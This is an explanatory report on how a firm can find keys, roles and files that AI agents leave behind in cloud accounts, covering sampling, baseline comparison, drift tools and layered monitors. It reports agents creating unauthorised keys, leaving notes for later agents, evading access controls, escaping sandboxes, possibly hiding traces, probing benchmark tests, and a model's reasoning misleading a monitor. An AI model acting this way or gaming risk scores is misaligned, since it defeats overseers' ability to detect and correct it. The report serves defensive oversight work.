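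Part of the reasoning behind audit sampling doesn't apply to residue. Auditors can tolerate some error because they are judging a total, and small errors in a large account may not change anyone's view of the company. But one working administrator key may be enough for an attacker, however many harmless events surround it. The PCAOB accepts sampling because the cost of examining everything usually outweighs the harm from a wrong conclusion, and it adds that when this isn't so, the only alternative is to examine all of the data. That exception applies to the few events that can create dangerous access, so the firm would have to review all of them.

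The PCAOB also warns that an auditor can't discover omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find bills that a company left off its books, the auditor might sample later payments instead. Anthropic's July review had a similar gap, since its list of runs left out the one with the fourth incident. The default log likewise omits the note in the sales-export bucket, so the firm would have to sample files from the bucket itself.

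The standard also ordinarily requires auditors who find fraud to consider its implications more broadly than those of a mistake. The firm could apply the same rule to its agents. A reviewer who finds a forgotten test key would delete it, but one who finds a key that an agent disguised as routine would have reason to stop sampling and read the log of everything that agent did.

Reviewers have somewhat less need to sample as software does more of the reading. In a 2024 release, the PCAOB noted that some auditors are using software more to analyse electronic records. It also amended its standards to reduce the chance that auditors who work this way will sign off without enough evidence.

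### When the risk score is wrong

Risk-weighted sampling directs staff to the events that a score rates most likely to matter, so how well it works depends on the score. The table compares four ways to choose which 500 of the firm's 20,000 events staff read. The plans differ in how many of the highest-scoring events staff read and how many others they pick at random.

| Plan | One bad event, scored among the top 100 | One bad event, scored low | 20 bad events, all scored low |
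|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Top 100, plus 400 at random | 100% | 2.0% | 33% |
| Top 400, plus 100 at random | 100% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Top 500 only | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A score doesn't need to be very accurate to be worth using. The third plan does better on average than simple random sampling if the score puts more than 2% of bad events in the top 400, the rate a random ranking would achieve. The second plan loses little if the score is wrong, since the chance of finding a bad event that was scored too low falls only from 2.5% to 2.0%.

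But a risk score tends to be wrong in the same way each time. If it gives one key a low value because the name looks routine, it will probably do the same for the next 19. An agent that knows what lowers the score can cause this deliberately. When the score is wrong, the firm has only its random readings to rely on, so the score doesn't help in the case where the firm most needs it.

Anthropic found an example when it tested one of its monitors on the transcript of the malicious PyPI package. The monitor, a language model that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour after a run has ended, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and outputs, the monitor flagged about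 50%. A company that used the first figure to decide which runs people should read would have ranked one of its most serious incidents near the bottom.

Reading a random sample of actions might have worked better here. If a person would have found the same half of that run's actions suspicious, five random actions would have included at least one of them 97% of the time. But nobody knew which run to open, and reading five actions from each of the 141,006 runs would have meant reading about 700,000 actions. A reader who also saw the model's reasoning might have accepted its explanation too.

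Removing the reasoning worked because that was where the agent could explain itself. A firm that scores audit-log events can similarly rely on what the cloud provider recorded, such as that a request created a key, and ignore names and descriptions that the agent chose.

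## Comparing what exists now with an approved baseline

Reviewers can also start from the results of an agent's work instead of its logs. The firm in the running example would keep a baseline, a list of approved resources and their settings. Before each reset, it would list what exists now, remove everything that matches the baseline and investigate what remains. An unapproved key that still works will be in the new list regardless of how many log entries it left.

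### The procedure

After the subtraction, the firm removes the changes that the task authorised. It uses the audit log to find out who made the others, and then decides what to do about each one. In pseudocode:

```
baseline = approved resources, each with its settings
current  = resources that exist now, each with its settings

for each identifier in baseline or current:
    before = baseline[identifier], or "absent"
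    after  = current[identifier], or "absent"
    if before == after: skip
    if the task authorised this exact change: skip
    actor = whoever made the change, from the audit log, or "unknown"
    decide: delete, revoke, restore or approve

carry out the decisions and list everything again
if the new list matches the decisions: save it as the baseline
```

Suppose the sales-export agent worked in a small account with five approved resources, and five more appeared during its run. The table applies the procedure to all ten of these invented resources.

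| Resource | In the baseline | At the reset | Who made the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales database | Present | Unchanged | | |
| Web server | Present | Unchanged | | |
| Backup bucket | Present | Unchanged | | |
| Reporting role | Can read one bucket | Same identifier, but can read and change every bucket | The agent | Restore the old permissions |
| Disk-space alert | Present | Absent | The agent | Restore |
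| Export key | Absent | Present | The agent, as authorised | |
| Export job | Absent | Present | The agent, as authorised | |
| Export bucket | Absent | Present | The agent, as authorised | |
| Extra web server | Absent | Present | The provider's automatic scaling | Approve |
| Second key | Absent | Present | The agent | Revoke |

Seven of the ten resources differ from the baseline, and three of those changes were authorised as part of the task. Of the other four, one is the extra server, which the provider's automatic scaling added. If a standing rule approved that change, staff would have to look closely at only three items.

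The reporting role is the easiest to miss because its identifier is in both lists, so a firm that compared only identifiers would find no difference. An agent can also give a role more access without changing the role's own settings, by editing a policy that several roles share, so the firm has to list policies and group memberships too. A firm that looked only for new resources would miss the deleted alert.

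The comparison depends heavily on how precisely the firm writes down what a task authorises. "One key that can write to the export bucket" would exclude the second key, but "whatever keys the export needs" would allow it. The firm also has to write this before the agent starts, because an agent that draws up the list afterwards can approve whatever it left behind.

Deleting an item immediately can break something that depends on it or destroy evidence. Google Cloud's Activity Analyzer reports when a service account or key last called a Google service. Google's guidance recommends backing up the logs of affected resources for forensic analysis, and disabling a suspect service account before deciding whether it's safe to delete. The post on tianpan.co suggests recording, for each clean-up, the agent's name, what staff removed, what they kept and why, and who signed off. At the next reset, staff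 could use that record to see why an odd-looking item is in the baseline.

### Net change and activity

The agent in the running example generates 20,000 log events but changes only 30 resources. If it had retried every step ten times, it would have generated about 200,000 events, but reviewers would still have 30 changes to sort. For a firm whose agents are getting busier, the method's main attraction is that the number of decisions depends on what the agents leave changed rather than on how much they did.

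The cost of producing the list depends on the size of the account. A cloud has no central list of everything in it. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, point out that scanning a whole account requires constant requests across every region and type of resource, which is expensive, delays detection and can exceed the provider's request limits. With a reset about every seven minutes, the firm may not finish one full scan before it needs the next.

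Yang and colleagues built a research system, NSync, that avoids the full scan by working out the net change from the audit log. It discards reads and repeated attempts, groups the remaining events by resource, and reduces each group by a few rules:

- If someone created a resource and never deleted it, NSync keeps the creation and drops any later modifications.
- If someone deleted a resource, NSync keeps the deletion and drops the modifications before it.
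- If someone only modified a resource, NSync keeps the modification.
- If someone attached one resource to another and then detached it, the two events cancel out.

The rules mostly don't depend on the order of events, which is useful because audit services can deliver entries out of order. Order does matter for permissions. If an agent narrowed a role and then widened it, reading those two entries in reverse would make the result look harmless. NSync keeps the modification without determining which change came last, and a reviewer can then query the role's current permissions.

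The firm could combine the two approaches. Before each reset, it could apply the log's net changes to the last baseline to predict what should exist, and it could run a full listing once a night. A resource found only in the listing would point to a gap in the log, while one found only in the prediction would point to a gap in the inventory.

### Which agent made the change

Comparing the current inventory with the baseline doesn't identify which agent caused a difference. At 200 resets a day, several agents probably work in the account at the same time, so a key that appears during one agent's run may belong to another.

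The audit log can show which agent instance made a change only if each instance has its own identity. When an agent uses a person's credentials, every later log attributes its actions to that person (*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual instances, not only for agent types or models. One way to do this is to use a delegated credential with separate identifiers for the person who authorised the work and the agent instance that did it, so the system that receives a request can log both (*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, 2025).

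Most organisations don't seem to have got this far. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The other 72% may be able to do so in some environments. But tracing an action to a sponsor is easier than tracing it to an instance. If one engineer sponsored every agent in the running example and the agents shared an account, the firm could be among the 28% and still not know which agent made the second key.

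When agents share an identity, comparing the inventory with the baseline still reveals an extra key, but not which agent created it. The audit log doesn't identify the agent either. Staff therefore have to ask the owners of every agent that was running at the time before they revoke anything, which makes the decision slower and riskier.

### What tags add

A tag is a short label attached to a resource. If every resource has a tag with the identifier of the agent that created it, staff can use a single query to list everything an agent created. This works even for resources so old that the firm no longer has the log entries for their creation. For kinds of resource that have no suitable field for a tag, tianpan.co's post suggests using names, for example by creating an agent's API keys in a project named after the agent.

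A review before a reset has to count any untagged resource as unexplained. Otherwise an agent could exempt a key from the review by leaving off its tag, and a careless script could do the same by accident. The post describes decommissioning as treating untagged resources as nonexistent, so it recommends that they fail review when somebody creates them. It also warns against tagging only the resources of new agents, which leaves those of older agents unlabelled. A firm that starts counting untagged resources as unexplained should therefore expect a long list of them at first, most of them presumably harmless.

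An agent that can write tags can also copy another agent's identifier. It's safer if the software that creates resources adds the tags and agents can't edit them. Staff can also check a suspicious tag against the log. Tags help much less with modified resources. The reporting role would still have its creator's tag, which wouldn't show who widened its permissions.

### Existing tools for detecting drift

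Engineers were comparing intended and actual infrastructure before agents became a concern. Many describe their cloud resources in text files, which a tool such as Terraform uses to create them. Engineers call a divergence between the files and the real resources configuration drift. *RIVA* (2026) lists bugs during creation, manual emergency fixes and automatic scaling among the causes of drift, so an agent is only one possible explanation for a difference.

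Terraform can compare only part of an account with the baseline in its files. According to Yang and colleagues, it can detect changes to resources it already manages but can't discover new ones created by other means. Suppose the firm had described the five approved resources in Terraform, and the sales-export agent used the provider's command line. Terraform would report the widened role and the missing alert, but none of the five new resources, including the second key. Commercial tools such as Firefly and env0 scan the whole account for unmanaged resources, with the costs described above.

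NSync also updates the Terraform files to match the account. In tests on 372 changes across five projects, its first attempt was correct 80% of the time on average, compared with 49% for a general-purpose Claude agent. With three attempts, at least one was correct in 97% of cases. These figures measure success at writing correct files, which is harder than noticing a change.

The bigger problem for a firm looking for residue is that NSync, even when it works, treats every change it finds as one that belongs in the files. Yang and colleagues leave telling wanted changes from unwanted ones to future work. Accepting every change is reasonable when trusted engineers made them, but after an agent's run NSync would write the second key into the approved baseline.

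Other tools leave the decision to people but shorten the list of differences they review. *tfdrift* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) ranks each difference by the type of resource and the setting that changed. For example, it ranks changes to access rules as critical and changes to tags and descriptions as low. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes in an AWS test environment, of which 34 involved automatic scaling and eight affected security. Showing only changes ranked high or critical cut the list to 17 and kept seven of the eight security changes. Bhagvanthakur reports this share as 94%, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be from under 1% to about 53%.

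Ranking tag changes as low priority would also cause trouble for a firm that relies on tags. Bhagvanthakur ranks them low because other software edits tags frequently and the edits rarely matter to operations. But an agent that relabelled its key as another agent's work would trigger only a low-ranked alert. The rules are configurable, so the firm could rank any change to an agent's identifier as critical.

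### How much agents leave behind

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. In the study, 18 combinations of model and agent software attempted 12 infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a database cluster, three times each. Hidden automated checks then examined the state of the systems. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the systems worked, 80.9% of checks on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and only 38.9% of checks on cleaning up.

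The clean-up figure comes from just two tasks. In one, agents had to repair a data-sharing service called Pelican and close the incident record, and they passed one of 54 checks. In the other, which involved the Slurm job scheduler, they passed 188 of 432 checks on packaging leftovers and scheduler limits that had drifted from their proper values. Weighting the two tasks equally would lower the pass rate to about 23%.

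Both tasks ran on clusters of virtual machines, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents leave keys in a cloud account. Some of what the checks counted, such as the incident record, was apparently part of the problem the agent had to fix, not something it had created. Still, all 18 combinations, including those with the best overall scores, left clean-up unfinished in at least one attempt, so a firm shouldn't assume that a more capable agent will clean up after itself.

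Gao and colleagues also used a language model to look for dangerous commands in the agents' action logs. They report 27 flagged commands out of 16,511. Of these, 22 involved probing the benchmark's own tests, and none was a failure to clean up. An agent that forgets to remove something leaves no command to flag, so reviewers have to check the resulting state to find what was left behind. However, an inventory comparison would be unlikely to reveal that one combination twice fetched the published solution to a task.

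These results don't cover managed cloud services, which Gao and colleagues plan to add. *Cloud Agent Damage Audit*, a proposal for a commercial pilot, reports no results but describes a more direct way to measure side effects in these services. The pilot would restore a known environment in Microsoft's Azure cloud, list its resources before and after an agent's run, and count the protected ones that had changed.

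### Gaps within the firm's own systems

A resource that an agent creates and deletes between two listings appears in neither, but it may have lasting effects. For example, an agent could create an administrator role, use it to widen a reporting role's permissions and then delete it. The comparison would find the widened permissions but miss the administrator role. Reviewers could rely on the default audit log for that, since it would record how the role was created, used and deleted.

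The comparison is much less help when only the contents of an approved resource have changed. The export bucket would still pass if it held the agent's note, just as OpenAI's package store was a legitimate resource when agents rebuilt their message board there. The default log omits the write, and even an optional data-operation entry would identify the file but not include its text.

The firm could instead extend the inventory to list every file in each bucket the agent can write to, along with the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) tests a related idea on ordinary computer files. Its file system, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of every file that a command created, deleted or modified. In 11 of the test tasks, a routine command had hidden destructive effects, and agents without YoloFS didn't reliably prevent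 the damage. With YoloFS, an agent could restore the earlier version, or a user could reject the changes before they became final. Finding the agent's note this way would be harder in a bucket that receives thousands of legitimate files a day, because each of those files would also appear as a difference.

The firm could also use the log to find services missing from the inventory. It could list every service in which the log recorded a creation over the past month, and check that the inventory covers each one. This still wouldn't find a task that an agent added to a server's own scheduler.

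Residue in the baseline itself causes longer-lasting trouble, because every later comparison will exclude it. *SWE-Residual* (2026) defines a similar condition for coding agents, in which an earlier agent declares a failed task complete and the next agent starts from whatever it left. If a firm automatically saved the state after each run as the next baseline, it would approve such leftovers without review. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by rebuilding the environment before every attempt, but a firm can't rebuild its working accounts 200 times a day.

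If the baseline already includes something the agent left behind, the log helps only if it goes back to the day the agent created it and someone rereads it. It would be better to build the first baseline by having someone name an owner and a purpose for each resource than by scanning what exists. Any resource without them would count as unexplained. The firm could also give each approval an expiry date, so that a mistaken one doesn't last indefinitely.

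### Accounts at other companies

An agent with internet access can also leave residue in systems that the firm cannot list. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report that their digital forensics company, Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours studying what OpenAI agents did between March and September 2026, using only public data. The agents seem to have been researching health statistics and other data, possibly for an evaluation. When they had trouble retrieving information, they used outside web services to get around their access limits. They also tried to create accounts with disposable email services, browser platforms and website scanners.

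Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the activity involved 55 websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected was public. Majid and colleagues found that the agents had tried to locate exposed configuration files, but found no evidence that they succeeded. The agents did get into test versions of some websites, but as far as the investigators know, the data they retrieved there was also public.

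A mailbox or account of this kind can survive a reset, and a later instance could use it if it obtained the login details. A comparison of OpenAI's own cloud resources wouldn't include the account, and the audit log for those resources wouldn't record its creation, because the account is on another company's system.

Public records of the activity were incomplete too. Some of the agents' tactics erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not use public information alone to rule out access to sensitive data. Other records disappear for ordinary reasons, as when an administrator deleted a wiki page where one agent had asked for help with its research, though a copy survives.

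The missing records don't establish that the agents meant to hide anything. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* begins by stating that agents erased records to stop auditors from tracing them, but later cites a Financial Times report that Asymmetric could not establish whether the concealment was intentional or resulted from constraints in a test. Pippa Thompson, an Asymmetric co-founder, said only that the agents may have been covering their tracks deliberately. Asymmetric's report also suggests that restrictions on web access may have prompted the workarounds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026). When Smalley wrote on 1 October, no outside expert had confirmed the findings. OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity consisted of routine research tasks.

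The evidence that could settle the question of intent is split between organisations. Majid said, in remarks relayed by Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning, while the affected websites hold some records of what the agents did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same problem in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face could see the traffic but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations met. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a target ask the responsible vendor to trace such activity to a particular run.

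A firm that wants to find accounts its agents have opened with other companies has to look beyond the audit log, to transcripts that may contain the sign-up and network records that may show a connection to the service. Even if the other company closes the account, the firm may not be able to reverse what the agent did with it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, notes that outside effects such as a sent message or a payment often can't be literally undone, and that only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back changes. The firm would do better to block sign-ups in advance and give agents only outside accounts that it opened itself, which it can include in the baseline.

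## Triage: letting software choose what people read

After an inventory comparison, the firm in the running example would still have too much to read. Its agents change 6,000 resources a day, and its staff could open only a tiny part of the 4 million log events that might explain those changes. Triage is an automated first pass that decides which records a person examines. Unlike random sampling, it selects records by their contents, so it can find a single bad event that a sample of 500 would probably miss, provided the software can recognise what is wrong with the event.

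### From fixed rules to a person

Triage systems usually apply cheap checks to everything and expensive checks to whatever remains. The firm could set up four stages:

1. Fixed rules run over every event and select certain kinds, such as requests that create a key, grant access or schedule a job.
2. A language model reads each selected event together with the events around it and the agent's task, and marks the ones that look wrong.
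3. Another model investigates the marked events. It can run searches, for example for everything that anyone has done with a particular key.
4. A person reads the results of the investigation and decides whether to revoke, restore or approve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rules select 20,000 events a day, the model passes on 300 and the investigation passes on 15. The sales-export agent's second key would be an easy case. Its creation matches a rule, the task needed only one key, and no approved program uses the second, so a person revokes it.

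A later stage cannot recover an event that an earlier one discarded. If each of the three automated stages passes on 90% of the harmful events it receives, human reviewers see about 73% of the total. This is a good reason to have the early stages pass on doubtful events and leave the later ones to remove false alarms.

A model can detect misconduct that nobody described in advance, including cases that a fixed rule would skip because its author didn't foresee them. But anyone can read a rule and work out what it skips, whereas a model's operators can't list what it will miss.

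### One event, one run or several agents

Each stage also needs a unit of judgement, which could be one event, a short sequence, a whole run or the combined work of several agents. The choice matters because events that look harmless alone can be harmful in sequence. Agents routinely read customer files and send data to outside addresses, but an agent that sends data out right after reading a customer file may be leaking the file.

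IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a deliberate version of this among its internal coding agents. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried several ways around it. The agent obscured suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously problematic, then switched to an approach that complied with the restrictions. A check on single actions could easily have missed the workarounds. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that judges a model's entire run so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

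Sometimes even a whole run is too small a unit to review. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) simulates a company where several agents handle security alerts. An attacker sends a phishing email with instructions that claim to come from a "trusted relay". One agent processes the email and passes on its conclusions, and another trusts them and adds the sender to a list of approved addresses. The agents then release the quarantined mail and report the problem as resolved. Most of the first agent's work is routine. The clearest sign of harm is the second agent's edit to the list, and a reviewer needs the first agent's records to see what led to it.

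Harmful sequences can also extend across resets. For example, one agent might create an empty role for a test on Monday, another might give the role access to the sales database during a repair on Tuesday, and a third might let an outside account use the role on Wednesday. Each change could look routine in its own log, but together they give an outsider the sales data. The firm could catch this by grouping events by the resource they affect, as the research system NSync does, and reviewing each resource's present state along with its history. Grouping by resource is probably the most useful approach for finding residue, because the reviewer needs to know what remains in the account rather than which run went wrong.

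A false-alarm rate also means something different per event than per reset. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events would flag about 20 of the 20,000 events before each reset, or 4,000 a day across the firm. If one flagged event were enough to flag a reset, the firm would flag practically every reset. To flag only 1% of harmless resets, the check could wrongly flag no more than roughly one harmless event in 2 million.

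### Rules that decide when a model reads

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much reading a model could skip if fixed rules chose what it read. Their rules check each action an agent is about to take. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command containing a certain pattern. Others match an action together with something earlier in the run, such as an outbound transfer after the agent has read sensitive data. When a rule matches, a model reads the task and the recent transcript, then rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the run.

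People didn't write these rules by hand. The system started with one broad rule, which sent the model every action that could change something or send information out. The model that did the auditing, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then studied the system's mistakes on practice runs and proposed new rules and new instructions for its own audits. The system kept a proposal only if it raised the score

*J* = *D* − *F* − 0.1 × *C*/*C*₀,

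where *D* is the share of harmful runs flagged, *F* is the share of harmless runs flagged, *C* is the average number of tokens the audit uses per run, and *C*₀ is the number it used at the start. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process and that providers charge for.)

The researchers tested the result on 149 transcripts of simulated office work from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark. The agent had done something harmful in 81 of them.

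| What the model audited | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with auditing every action, the tuned system used 69% fewer tokens and flagged half as many harmless runs, but it also found fewer harmful ones. In the middle row, the model with its starting instructions audited most of the actions and still missed 63% of the harmful runs, so choosing what to read is only part of the problem. The researchers tuned the rules and the instructions together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

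Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five of these, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were an upgrade to a software dependency and a call to a programming interface that was not on the keyword list. Two more were clicks in a web browser, which the transcript recorded by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model read the decisive action but rated it too leniently. A firm's rules for residue could fail in the same ways, for instance by including the usual request for creating a key but omitting a less common one that also returns a working credential.

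The 72.8% includes refusals, which Zhang and colleagues counted as detections. The model provider's safety filters refused 15 of the tuned system's 347 audit requests, mostly because the transcripts contained harmful material. In one case, the task asked for screenshots taken "silently", and removing that word ended the refusal. Of the system's 59 detections, 14 were based only on refusals. Without those 14, it would have flagged at least 55.6% of the harmful runs. Treating a refusal as an alarm is cautious, but a person then has to read the record without any explanation from the model.

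The choice of test runs may also make the system look better than it is. The benchmark labels each run twice, once by checking the final state of the environment and once by having a model judge the transcript. Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs on which both labels agreed. This gave them reliable labels, but it excluded runs that ended in an unsafe state but had transcripts the judge rated safe. Runs in which an agent carelessly leaves things behind would often fall into that group.

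They also ran two simulated attacks, in which one agent tried to obtain a secret key and another tried to have a database destroyed. In each scenario, the tuned system flagged all ten attack runs and raised no false alarms in ten harmless runs. It used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than auditing every action. Ten detections out of ten is still reasonably compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

### Condensing a run once

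Those rules select material for one question at a time, and the firm may later have another. After reading about the July incident, for example, it might want to know whether any of its own agents left messages in a package store during the past month. A model could reread 6,000 transcripts to find out, but it would have to reread them for each new question.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, propose that a model read each transcript once and write a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did and what happened. This model is instructed to leave out any judgement and isn't told which rules the organisation will later want to check. When a new rule comes up, a second model compares it with the ledger alone.

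The researchers tested this on 900 transcripts from three benchmarks, with rules such as "do not send email to anyone the user did not mention". The model gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a transcript that breaks the rule scores higher than one that doesn't, counting ties as half. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

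On four of the eight sets of rules, a small model reading narrative ledgers was significantly more accurate than the same model reading full transcripts. No difference was detected on the other four. On rules from the SHADE-Arena benchmark that combine several facts, the ledger reader scored 0.777, compared with 0.713 for a model more than twice its size reading the full transcripts. Most of the ledger reader's gain over the same small model reading full transcripts came from the rule about unmentioned recipients, where the score rose from 0.591 to 0.840. The larger model did better on another benchmark's rules that required counting orders and adding up payments.

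The savings depend on how often the organisation asks a question. One check of a full SHADE-Arena transcript used about 30,100 tokens, and one check of its ledger used about 2,100. A single check including the writing took 34,000, so writing the ledger cost roughly 31,900. If *k* is the number of checks, the ledger is cheaper when

31,900 + 2,100*k* < 30,100*k*,

which happens once *k* exceeds 1.14, or in practice from the second check. With eight checks, the ledger took about a fifth of the tokens. A firm that asks one fixed question before each reset and never returns to the records would save nothing.

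Someone reading a ledger can't find a fact that its writer omitted. Nagarajan and colleagues found that ledgers lost evidence buried in long tool outputs and in the contents of messages, and that they failed when they didn't record who had taken each action. A ledger might record that the sales-export agent wrote a file to the bucket but omit the sentence in that file addressed to the next agent. The firm could keep the original transcripts so that a model can reread them when a question depends on such details, but the firm would first have to suspect that something was missing.

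They also tried extracting identifiers such as addresses, amounts and file paths with fixed rules rather than a model. This worked better than ledgers on some rules about single actions, although the comparison wasn't entirely fair on one benchmark, because half the transcripts the models read omitted tool calls that the extraction could use. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, extraction scored only 0.624. An audit log already resembles such an extract, so a firm may not need a model to answer simple questions like "did this agent create a key?"

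### Formal rules for sequences

Some of the firm's questions are about the order of events, such as whether an agent revoked every temporary key before its reset. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a method called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which divides this kind of work between a model and a logical procedure. The model only labels what happened at each step, for example "received an invoice" or "paid an invoice". The procedure then checks the sequence of labels against rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

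In that language the firm could write its rule about temporary keys as

always (*temporary key created* → (no *reset* until *key revoked*)).

After each event, the procedure rewrites the rule so that it contains only what still has to be true. When the agent creates a temporary key, the procedure adds an obligation, "no reset until key revoked". Unrelated events leave the obligation unchanged. Revoking the key removes it, and a reset before then breaks the rule. The procedure can then report which rule the agent broke and at which event. With several keys, the firm would need a copy of the rule for each, or revoking one key would cancel the obligation to revoke another.

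Requiring every temporary key to be revoked before the reset lets TRAC give a definite answer at that point. No finite log can violate the rule "Every temporary key must eventually be revoked", because the agent could always revoke the key later, so TRAC would return "not violated or satisfied yet" at every reset.

Alamdari and colleagues proved that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labels are perfect. They also tested TRAC with labels supplied by models, on logs of agents acting in three simulated environments: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game and running a science experiment. They scored 40 runs per method with a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. TRAC with small labelling models matched or exceeded frontier models that judged the logs directly. In controlled experiments, direct judging became less accurate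 as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. This matters for audit logs, where thousands of entries may separate the creation of a key from the reset.

The researchers worked out the correct answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels, so their experiments measure how well the models label events, not whether a rule expresses what its author wanted. Labelling may be easier in a cloud audit log, where the provider names each type of request and ordinary software can recognise when a key is created. Labelling a key "temporary" is harder, because the log doesn't record why the agent made it. The firm has to get the reason from the list of changes the task authorised.

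### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has described two versions of the triage it runs on its own agents. Its figures are self-reported and mostly concern transcripts.

IT Brief UK reports that by March 2026 OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for five months. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's models, read each run, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. It labelled suspicious runs by category and severity and sent them to people. Out of tens of millions of runs, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic.

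OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the miss rate, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose there were 1,000 bad runs, of which employees reported the 20 most obvious, and the monitor flagged those 20 and 300 of the others. It would still have missed 68% of the bad runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure misses on real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but the company notes that the test is easier than real use in several ways.

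The newer system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described on 29 October, has four automated layers, numbered from zero. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains what each does:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that search a model's internal activity for worrying patterns.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
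- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the transcripts from before and after, run code and reconstruct what happened.
- Layer 3, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs, system telemetry and past incidents, and decides whether to alert a person.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published designs similar to OpenAI's, with low-compute probes followed by a model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. Their designs are meant to catch people misusing a model, not a model misbehaving on its own. Most firms that rent a model from a provider couldn't build the probe layer, because they can't see the model's internal activity.

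OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It is still evaluating whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can use this sample to estimate how much the probes miss. A bad run that gets past the probes has only a 5% chance of being selected, but if agents repeat the behaviour in 20 such runs, the chance that at least one reaches layer 1 is 64%. Training runs for the most capable models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1.

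To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to stop the activity, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay. The company had also strengthened its monitors in response to this same incident, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

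The claim also holds only if responders would have acted on the alert. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on those evaluations in July, but staff received an alert about the agents in June and let the evaluation continue.

A live case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, using DNS, the system that translates web addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, during the run, as Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most capable models for 11 days. One success isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, and Diario TI points out that OpenAI's description doesn't include one. METR and Redwood Research also found flaws in the earlier version of the monitoring system,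 and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Why most alerts are false

Even OpenAI can't have someone respond to every alert at any hour. Diario TI reports that, because of false alarms, only alerts from training the company's most capable models can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other work reach people during office hours. OpenAI has switched off these urgent notifications for internal Codex traffic, the closest equivalent to an ordinary firm's agents. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

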